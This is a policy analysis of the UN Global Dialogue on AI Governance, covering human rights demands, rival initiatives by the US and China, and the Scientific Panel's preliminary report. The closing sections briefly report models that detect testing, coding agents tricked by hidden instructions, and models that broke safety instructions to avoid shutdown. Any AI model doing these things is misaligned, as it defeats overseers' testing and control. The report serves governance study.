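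The joint report calls for such thresholds in medicine, the courts and social protection, set for each population group. Tech Global Institute, a policy lab, asked in Geneva that suppliers publish failure rates by language, gender, disability, region and skin tone.

Some countries already require parts of this. South Korea's ambassador said that the country's AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact systems to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. The Netherlands has a fundamental rights assessment for algorithms and a public register of the algorithms its government uses. A vice president of KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, described an executive board that reviews AI products before release. He also pointed out a gap when AI agents from several companies work together, because each company may have defined the risks differently.

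Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, told the session that most companies' checks are just documentation, done after the main design decisions and without the people affected. She said companies assess their systems properly where the law compels them, mainly in the European Union, and then sell the same systems elsewhere without an equivalent check. Dad wanted the same duty to apply in every market, and she wanted companies to repeat the assessment whenever a system gains important new abilities. Repeating the assessment would also address a weakness in Türk's comparison, because a drug stays the same after approval, while developers keep updating AI systems.

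Participants at a Geneva meeting on 8 July, described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), agreed that the responsibility applies to companies of every size, but start-ups often lack the staff and technical means to meet it. The UN human rights office and the consultancy BSR plan to publish a practical guide for product teams in early 2027.

A harder objection is that the "precautionary approach" the joint report wants as the baseline for all AI could delay useful tools. Sonia Livingstone of the Scientific Panel said that evidence of human rights violations is currently much stronger than evidence of benefits in many everyday settings, such as homes and schools. That supports caution, but she also counted the failure to realise AI's benefits as a risk to human rights. If a clinic has no radiologist, a long delay in approving a useful diagnostic tool can lead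 to deaths. Precaution is therefore easier to justify for welfare checks or policing, where the state can keep using human officials, than as a baseline for all AI.

### Remedies for people who suffer harm

In the welfare example, a claimant whom the software wrongly accuses first needs to know that software was involved, and then needs someone who can correct the mistake. The joint report recommends laws that name an accountable person in such decisions and set reasonable time limits for a remedy. Türk said that person would need authority, competence, time, independence and the power to change or stop the system, which would rule out an official who has thirty seconds to approve each case.

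Compensation is more difficult because the claimant must prove what went wrong without access to the model. Kakkar suggested that companies might sometimes have to show that their system did not cause the harm. The coalitions also want governments to cooperate on tracing harm to particular design choices and dividing responsibility among the companies involved. El Fallah Seghrouchni warned that tracing harm becomes very hard when several AI agents contribute to one result. She proposed that public bodies record what each agent does and when, and appoint a human responsible for questions of rights.

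A late remedy can be useless to refugees. Elizabeth Tan of the UN refugee agency said that when an AI tool translates an interview or sorts cases, an error can affect whether someone gets access to asylum. The person may not know how the decision was made or how to challenge it.

### Limits on surveillance and other "red lines"

The coalitions also want outright bans or moratoria, which they call red lines. Their list, which they describe as incomplete, includes:

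- mass surveillance with faces or other biometric data;
- social scoring that leads to worse treatment;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- systems that enable lethal force, or select targets without meaningful human control;
- systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Human rights law requires any surveillance that interferes with privacy to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. The welfare ministry might meet these requirements if it asked a judge for permission to examine one suspect's bank records, but it would almost certainly fail if it scanned every face on the street to find claimants with secret jobs.

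A 2024 General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI supports such prohibitions only in part, though the joint report says it supports them explicitly. The resolution calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it does not contain the coalitions' list. The items on lethal force also fall outside the Dialogue, which excludes military AI, at least where they concern armed forces.

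Raman Jit Singh Chima defended red lines in a keynote to the closing plenary on 7 July, speaking for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network founded in 1990 with members in over 60 countries. In APC's published text (2026), Chima felt "a bit uneasy" about discussing AI as if it had no history. The pressure to design institutions for AI began while governments were still struggling to govern the internet. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Chima recalled Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, which led the UN to strengthen its protection of privacy. The rush to use AI, often through partnerships between governments and AI companies, now puts those gains at risk.

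In August, Aneja and Gupta complained on the Global Network Initiative's blog that the Dialogue had largely ignored warfare and domestic surveillance. The resolution explains the first omission but not the second. Several speakers, including Türk and the digital rights group Access Now, did raise surveillance in the human rights session, but delegates in the parallel session on safety will have missed it. Aneja and Gupta also criticized the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel's report more broadly for describing harms without clearly identifying who was responsible. They want the Dialogue to set expectations for companies and governments instead of deliberating about harms that researchers have already documented well.

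### How affected people would shape the conclusions

According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, people in the Global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI. The civil society groups do not think that a seat in the room is enough to protect them. The Centre for Communication Governance and the Global Network Initiative proposed several ways to turn attendance into influence:

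- mixed working groups of governments, companies, academics and civil society that prepare proposals between the first and second Dialogues;
- reserved places for civil society and academic organisations;
- a published first draft of any formal outcome, on which everyone can comment;
- an explanation of how the organisers used the contributions or why they rejected them;
- translations beyond the UN's six official languages, which three billion people do not speak.

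The fourth proposal would probably achieve the most for the least money. Without it, groups that submit evidence cannot tell whether anyone read it.

Supporters of a planned Citizens' Track want to help hundreds of communities hold assemblies about AI and connect the results to the Dialogue at fixed "docking points". In the closing plenary, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that governments should treat such participation as a source of evidence. Workers, for example, often understand the effects of automation before researchers measure them.

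Over ten years, the helpline run by Dad's organisation documented more than 23,000 cases of abuse involving technology. It recorded fake intimate images of women years before the subject reached global policy debates. The organisation also knows that automated moderation fails in Urdu. Dad said that an early warning system for AI harms therefore already exists but lacks money. The cases are good evidence of what goes wrong but much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because many victims never call. The Scientific Panel could use them to decide what to study next.

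Civil society groups can also be unrepresentative. Nobody elected them, and an organisation that can send staff to Geneva may know little about a village without internet access. Global Partners Digital (2026) describes the Global Digital Rights Coalition as a mix of groups from the Global Majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) and the Global North. That mix reduces the problem but does not remove it. Community assemblies could do better if the organisers chose participants who reflect the population instead of relying only on volunteers.

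### What governments said about human rights

The Dialogue's national statements suggest that not all governments would accept a human rights basis. The legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! blog post of 16 October. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, however, called for human-centric AI that follows international human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments are divided over whether a global approach based on human rights is needed.

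Comparing words can show what a delegation chose to say in a few minutes. Statements by the Group of 77 and China reflect the points that its members can agree to emphasise. The group was silent on human rights, so they were evidently not among those points.

But silence does not prove opposition. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, explicitly addressed human rights on its own, although the group did not. Brazil is also a member, and its representative told the human rights session that companies should carry more liability and that governments should take a broad view of human rights in AI. The Group of 77 had also joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, including its item on human rights. In 2025 Japan signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that covers human rights and democracy.

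A government can praise human rights in Geneva and use AI to watch protesters at home, so its statements don't prove good conduct. It would be more revealing to compare which governments require impact assessments, publish the algorithms they use and give people a way to appeal.

Ayalew and colleagues see a better chance of agreement on universal access to AI technology and governments' ability to set conditions for that access. This theme recurs in the statements, fits the UN's work on development and could lead to commitments. Their reading of the politics is convincing, because developing countries have asked for access from the start and few governments would speak against it.

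Whether it would protect people depends on the conditions. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable, without asking who profits or whether the technology works. Access Now's speaker said people need agency as well as access. In the welfare example, cheap access to the fraud software would not help the 600 minority speakers. If the agreement also required the supplier to disclose error rates for each language group, it would achieve part of what the human rights groups want, even if the text never used the words "human rights". South Korea's ambassador also linked the two approaches by calling access to AI a basic right.

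### Complaints about the meeting, and the replies

Many critics thought the meeting itself fell short of its promise of inclusion. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue, the two Co-Chairs answered questions at a MAP-AI session, as recorded in the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Several organisations said they had had no chance to engage and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also asked how the organisers chose contributors and used their input.

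*Speaking time.* In the human rights session, microphones switched off automatically when a speaker's time ran out. The rule at least applied to everyone, and it interrupted South Korea's ambassador as well as civil society speakers. One panel's moderator gave each member 30 seconds for a second answer. Egriselda López defended similarly tight limits in the closing plenary as a way to hear people who had not yet spoken, and Rein Tammsaar asked everyone to email their statements. Emailed statements can add to the written record, but they do not create an exchange between governments and their critics. Several speakers on the list did not appear when called. The joint report recommends that the organisers confirm speakers and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead.

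Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum, a network of religious organisations, attended the Dialogue and describes it in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026) as a closed meeting for delegates whom the organisers had vetted beforehand. Some screening is normal at a UN meeting, but the Co-Chairs' recorded replies do not explain how the organisers chose among applicants. Tammsaar acknowledged the criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate even all member states.

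*Travel and visas.* Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub Africa, who co-led the human rights session, said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to reach Geneva, while some others had paid only €200. She named people, including an AI worker, who could not come because they had no visa. She wanted governments to open up the algorithms that help decide visa applications, and proposed an "AI passport" to make travel easier. Bonyo called the passport her personal view, according to the United Nations transcript, although Richardson presents it as an idea from African representatives. Tammsaar replied to the general complaint by pointing to efforts to finance travel. Funding helps with fares but not with visa refusals, because national governments issue the visas.

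*Missing voices.* Tammsaar told the closing plenary that more than 4,200 people had registered, and the next day he said 2,200 had participated. Neither figure shows how many stayed away for lack of money or a visa. López accepted that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. She said regional consultations had worked especially well for this reason, and urged stakeholders to organise deliberately to bring these groups in next time. That leaves much of the work to organisations with little money. Civil society also had difficulty reaching governments, which sent only 19 of the 180 people at the various meetings on 8 July.

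The coalitions want the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations in Nairobi at the 2026 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to everyone. This would spare many African groups a trip to Europe or the United States. It would not help them attend the Dialogue itself in May 2027, when participants from abroad will need permission to enter the United States. The joint report asks the UN to help them with visas, but the American government will decide whether to grant them.

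## Governments that prefer other routes

The United States, which will decide on those visas, does not want the UN to govern AI. On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The United States has since expanded a group of governments concerned with supply chains and agreed voluntary commitments with AI companies. China backs the UN forum but has also founded its own organisation. A third route, the Paris Call, began in November 2026 with six countries and ten companies.

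### The American argument

Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the American case in a New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. The administration wants to update existing laws for particular uses and sectors, so that companies can expect future rules to resemble current ones. It also wants national legislation to protect children, intellectual property and workers. The United States therefore accepts some regulation of AI but wants national governments to do the regulating.

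According to Kratsios, policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks could have brought abundance decades ago if people had not abandoned it. He said the Dialogue is one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear".

On liberty, Kratsios told the Security Council that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations transcript. He did not explain how this would happen. Presumably, a body strong enough to control AI everywhere could also decide what people may do or say with it, and no electorate could vote it out. The administration also worries about who would influence such a body. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese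 companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Kratsios offered developing countries American technology instead. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available systems, and keeping sensitive data in the country, while its own companies catch up. Four American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help with financing. Volunteers in a "Tech Prosperity Corps", a new branch of the Peace Corps, would help governments use AI in public services.

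This is a serious offer, because many developing countries complained in Geneva about a lack of money and skills. The objection to the Dialogue is weaker, because Kratsios was arguing against a body that could adopt rules, which the Dialogue cannot do. But his worry about the future has some basis. Just before the American speaker took the floor in Geneva, Bahrain's minister described exploratory work towards a global AI treaty, though even that project is supposed to respect national policy priorities.

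The promise of sovereignty is also incomplete, because a country may own its data centre and still depend on a decision in Washington for the newest models. Kratsios said of American companies and the infrastructure they sell, "They build it; it's yours." But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the American government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and that many of Washington's partners wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to frontier models. The paper combines a briefing by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, with a summary of a discussion on 23 July whose participants remain anonymous.

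### Objecting without staying away

The United States has opposed the UN's role but has not always avoided the meetings. In August 2025 it objected to resolution 79/325, on AI, but let it pass without a vote. The same morning, according to the United Nations, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. It could easily have done the same with the AI resolution.

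A month later, no American representative attended the Dialogue's launch, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Microsoft and Meta did take part. Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American AI Action Plan, while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about closing gaps in capacity. In October, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), and offered to work with other countries on innovation.

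The sharpest conflict came on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Scientific Panel. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

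The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel does not regulate anything, though, and one of the Dialogue's seven subjects is human rights.

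The vote showed how isolated the United States was, but the 117 governments in favour were approving a list of experts and may not agree on what the UN should do about AI. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted yes but asked the Panel's members to publish how they would write reports and settle disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

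By June the American tone had softened somewhat. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, remained "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Nextgov reports. But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how to cooperate on these issues.

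On 7 July, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke for the United States in Geneva, where many other countries had sent ministers. She did not repeat the attack on global governance. According to the United Nations transcript, she said that people will benefit from AI only if they use it widely, and that governments can help by using it well themselves and by building trust. On security, she argued that companies know the state and direction of AI development and governments do not, so only voluntary cooperation between the two is "agile enough" to meet new problems without stifling innovation.

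Strickland's point about knowledge is correct, but it weakens her conclusion. If only the companies know what their models can do, a government that relies on voluntary cooperation cannot easily tell when a company leaves something out. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about extreme risks from AI, made a similar point in the closing plenary but drew the opposite conclusion. He said competition prevents companies from slowing down even when their leaders would like to, so international pressure has to help them do so.

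The United States is therefore willing to talk about AI policy at the UN but refuses to let the UN direct it. It also accepts joint texts in smaller groups. It endorsed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi, and in September 2026 the White House announced that a meeting of G20 ministers on innovation had ended with a consensus statement. By contrast, it has not attended the UN's human rights review. Participants in the Dialogue can expect to hear the American view but not to get American consent.

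### Pax Silica and the White House accord

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that want secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department coordinates it. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama joined, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues.

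For El Salvador, Costa Rica and the European Union, at least, the American group is not a replacement for the UN. El Salvador joined it ten days before its ambassador opened the Dialogue as Co-Chair. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations on the resolution, and the European Union supports the Dialogue.

The benefits to members are less clear. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The aim is a platform that certifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so they can pass through ports and customs faster. Panama will test it first. The three projects would cost at most $150 million, while Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Several people in the Brookings discussion asked what Pax Silica had to offer without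 a public framework or roadmap.

Schoemaker takes Pax Silica more seriously, arguing that membership depends on political alignment and that the arrangement already determines who may buy computing power. This probably overstates its influence, because American export controls are older than the group and the United States can restrict chip sales without it. But a government that wants those chips still has a good reason to sign.

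For companies, the administration relies on promises. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026 in *What's In A Name?*

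The accord became more concrete in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could partly solve the problem with Strickland's argument by checking what the companies report.

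However, the companies are to hire the auditors themselves, and the first deadline comes before the standards. The American government is a large customer, so it could press a company that breaks its promise. In June, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. That order was about the government's freedom to use AI, not safety, so the pressure may not always favour caution. Other governments have no part in the accord and presumably no right to see the audits, although their citizens use the same models.

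### China's support for the UN and its own organisation

China's case begins with equality between states. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that all countries have the right to develop AI and should have an equal part in the decisions and benefits (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). In the same speech, he called the Dialogue and the Panel important platforms for building consensus (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). In April 2026, another Chinese diplomat, Li Song, described the UN as the main channel for governing AI (China Daily, *Envoy*, 2026).

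Ma had told the Security Council the day before that countries should not build "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS reads as a reference to American export controls. He also promised developing countries 200 training and support programmes on AI and the digital economy. China argues that a country cannot have an equal voice in AI while another country decides whether it may buy the chips it needs.

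CSIS argues, less generously, that Beijing sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain goodwill, because standards based on a broad international consensus would reduce American influence. Both explanations could be true, and many developing countries want what China says it wants, whatever China's reasons. An emphasis on sovereignty would also suit any government that does not want others to examine how it uses AI at home. This is a problem for the civil society groups that want human rights law as the common standard.

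While supporting the UN, China prepared the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and it is meant to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

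António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, and repeated that every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence makes it hard to describe WAICO as a project against the UN, though he may also have thought that attending would give him more influence over it.

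The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Asian members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. No Western country signed. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference in Shanghai that week, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), which means many of those represented did not join.

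Participants in the Brookings discussion said that WAICO had few African members. Ten of the founders are African, which is more than a third, but 44 of the 54 African countries in the UN were not founders. According to Fudan University (2026), Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed on 31 July, along with Brunei, Georgia, Iran and Vietnam, which brought the total number of signatories to at least 36.

The same participants thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The criticism about commitments seems fair, since the Chinese reports of the agreement describe aims and principles but no duties for members. Still, an organisation with a headquarters can hire staff and run programmes all year, while the Dialogue meets for two days. If China funds WAICO, it may become useful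 to its members even without power over them.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

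Unlike Pax Silica and WAICO, the Paris Call is mainly about safety, and it brings governments and leading developers into the same agreement. But it has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" are a serious weakness, because a company can decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model. The alerts may prove more valuable, because if one developer finds criminals using its model in a new way, the others can check their own models before the same thing happens to them.

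### Do these routes compete with the Dialogue?

| Route | Who takes part | What they promise | What others can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the United States and the European Union | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Nothing under the declaration, but Washington controls exports of its own technology |
| White House accord | The American government and leading AI companies | Safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 | Nothing directly, because the commitments are voluntary |
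| WAICO | At least 36 countries, none of them Western | Cooperation on developing and governing AI | No duties for members in the published accounts |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about incidents | Nothing; no deadlines or common limits |

Like the Dialogue, these routes give other countries no way to force a developer to make a model safer. Their advantage is that some participants control things other countries need, such as chips, money or the models themselves, while the Dialogue's advantage is its membership. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said in Geneva that the UN could be "a reference point" for groups such as the G7 and the G20, which will continue to hold their own talks.

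One participant in the Brookings discussion suggested that the UN coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks, as a conductor coordinates an orchestra. The comparison is a little optimistic because governments, unlike musicians, have not agreed to follow a conductor, but it fits some technical tasks well. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside audits in Washington and outside testing in Paris. If both sets of checks used the same terms and formats, a regulator in Nairobi or San José could understand them without learning two systems. Costa Rica's proposal for compatible incident reports would provide some of this compatibility. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident without merging their laws.

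For this to work, companies and governments would have to share the results. An audit that only the White House can read adds nothing to the Dialogue, nor does an alert shared only among sixteen signatories. The participants at Brookings suggested deciding which information should be public and which should go only to institutions and evaluators. This compromise is sensible because details of a dangerous capability could help criminals.

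Technical standards are a harder case because the routes compete. CSIS says the United States aims to make its technology the standard in practice by selling it widely. China wants countries to agree on standards through international bodies. A health ministry that buys a complete American system largely accepts American standards too, whatever governments later say at the UN. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The United States already has an initiative for such standards. If the two countries do split, a ministry that uses agents from both might have to secure and test them in two different ways.

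Pax Silica and WAICO could also lead other governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps, as several participants feared. The membership lists suggest that a country can still join both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spoke in Shanghai in praise of China's leadership three weeks after the Washington summit. Kazakhstan has minerals and a location that both the United States and China value. A poorer country with less to offer may find it harder to belong to both groups.

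The routes also compete for governments' attention. Between 25 June and 20 July 2026, a government that wanted to follow all the meetings needed people in Washington, Geneva and Shanghai. The United States and China can manage that easily, but a small foreign ministry may have one official for all digital policy. The Dialogue would save such a country work if it brought together the results of the other meetings, rather than adding to that work by repeating them.

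The people at Brookings expected little from the UN General Assembly in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific. They suggested responses to incidents with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and reporting on AI risks to the financial system. Helberg has shown interest in similar problems, namely cybersecurity and deepfakes, and Ma called for a joint international response to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks. Both governments could work on these problems without accepting a global regulator. Neither has committed to doing so through the Dialogue, and that lack of commitment matters for the common understandings due in 2027.

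## Whether safety or capacity-building should come first

Even the Dialogue's supporters disagree about what it should deal with first. According to ITU, governments were the only group in the written consultation to rank capacity-building first, while most others chose safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the effects of AI on society, the economy and culture. The consultation is too crude to show that governments want to catch up on AI and everyone else wants to slow it down. The Scientific Panel's report, written for the same meeting, contains good evidence for both priorities.

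### What the consultation asked

Respondents could select up to four of the resolution's seven subjects as their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by [their] entity". This wording is from the form as reproduced in the submission of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition.

Respondents did not have to rank their choices on the form, so the ranking presumably reflects how many members of each group ticked each subject, and a few ticks can decide which one comes first. Suppose that 82 of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 78 ticked safety, while 80 of 100 civil society groups ticked safety and 77 ticked capacity-building. The two groups would have different top priorities, even though more than three quarters of each group ticked each subject. The real gap may be much larger. ITU's press release gives only the order, without percentages or the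 number of respondents in each group. The United Nations says that the submissions are on its consultations page, so a researcher could count them.

The question also mixes what respondents consider most urgent with where they plan to be active. A health ministry might consider unsafe AI the more urgent problem for the world but tick capacity-building because it plans to work on that. A laboratory that tests models will tick safety because testing is its job. Some of the difference between governments and other groups may therefore reflect the kind of work they do.

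The submissions are not a representative sample, because they came only from organisations that heard about the call, had staff to write the answers and thought it worth the effort. Even if every UN member had answered once, governments would have supplied less than 13% of the 1,532 submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, which makes it harder to dismiss the preference for safety as a concern of rich countries, but that figure combines all groups of respondents.

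The individual answers are more informative than the ranking. The Global Digital Justice Forum chose safety because the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by scientists from many countries, found that evidence of harm is growing rapidly while current approaches rely on voluntary measures. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, ticked both safety and capacity-building. Respondents could tick up to four options, so they could easily avoid choosing between the two, as governments had already shown in February that they wanted to do.

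### The Scientific Panel and its report

The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, in the vote that the United States had requested. ITU says the appointments followed an open call and then an independent review. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most that the resolution allows. The Panel elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helped to develop the methods behind today's AI and now warns of its extreme risks. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

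The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its report. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the UN's climate panel spends six to seven years on an assessment and its biodiversity panel three, which lets outside experts review the drafts thoroughly. The Panel had good reason to call its text "preliminary", and its first full report is due in 2027.

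The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July and covers seven domains. For each domain, the table gives one finding that supports putting safety first and one that supports putting capacity-building first, where the report has them.

| Domain | Finding that favours safety | Finding that favours capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
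| AI science and its likely progress | Some models can tell when people are testing them | The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Students who relied on an ordinary chatbot did worse later | AI eye screening in India helped patients because a care network already existed |
| Economy | Little directly; the findings concern jobs and who gains | Firms benefit only after investing in skills, data and new ways of working |
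| Security and environment | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | Countries with little expertise of their own are more exposed |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by chatbots persuaded people as well as true ones | Among 23 countries, strategies against disinformation were the exception |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Abusers made sexual deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries | More than 1,000 languages have the foundations for good AI but remain unserved |
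| Governance and reliability | Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems do not yet exist | Most countries cannot assess frontier models themselves |

Some of this evidence is weaker than the report suggests. For example, the Panel argues that institutions shape how AI affects jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Institutions may explain part of this difference, but part may also come from which workers were studied, since the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs.

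### How the Panel obtained its main figures

The Panel took its figures on computing power from a study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and three colleagues. In 2025, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. Because the study covers only known clusters, a country that keeps its machines secret will appear to have fewer of them. The summary of the Panel's report omits the word "known". One chart caption gives the United States close to 75% of all AI computing capacity in the world, which a list of 500 clusters cannot establish. The study also assigns machines to countries by location, not ownership, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia would count as Malaysian.

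ASML makes the machines for producing advanced chips, TSMC produces the chips and Nvidia designs them, and each company has at least 80% of its market. Private companies built 91% of the notable models of 2025. China produced about a third of these models, more than twice its share of the known computing power. China may have more machines than the list includes, or its developers may use computing power more efficiently. If the second explanation is right, other countries have some reason to invest in people even when they cannot afford the largest clusters.

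According to the report's summary, the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. This range combines two trends in data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long human experts need for a set of software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human experts' time, at which it succeeds half of the time. The horizon doubled every 6.6 months over the longer trend and every 4.6 months after October 2024.

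The difference between the two rates compounds quickly. If today's best model can handle one-hour tasks, the slower rate leads to tasks of about three and a half hours after one year and 12 hours after two, while the faster rate leads to six hours and then 37, nearly a full working week. The horizon is a good measure of the speed of progress, but it is a poor guide to whether a hospital or ministry can rely on a model, because a success rate of one half is too low for many purposes and software tasks with a clear goal are easier for AI than most office work.

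*The lag in safeguards.* The UN's press release on the report, United Nations (2026), begins with the warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. No single measurement stands behind this. The Panel infers it from several observations:

- Models now get almost perfect scores on many standard tests, which therefore no longer distinguish between them.
- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely decide which results governments see.
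- In laboratory experiments, some models violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

The inference is convincing, although its sources overlap. The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is Bengio, for several of its general statements. The Global Digital Justice Forum relied on the same report when it chose to put safety first. Readers who see the warning in all three may think that three groups reached it independently.

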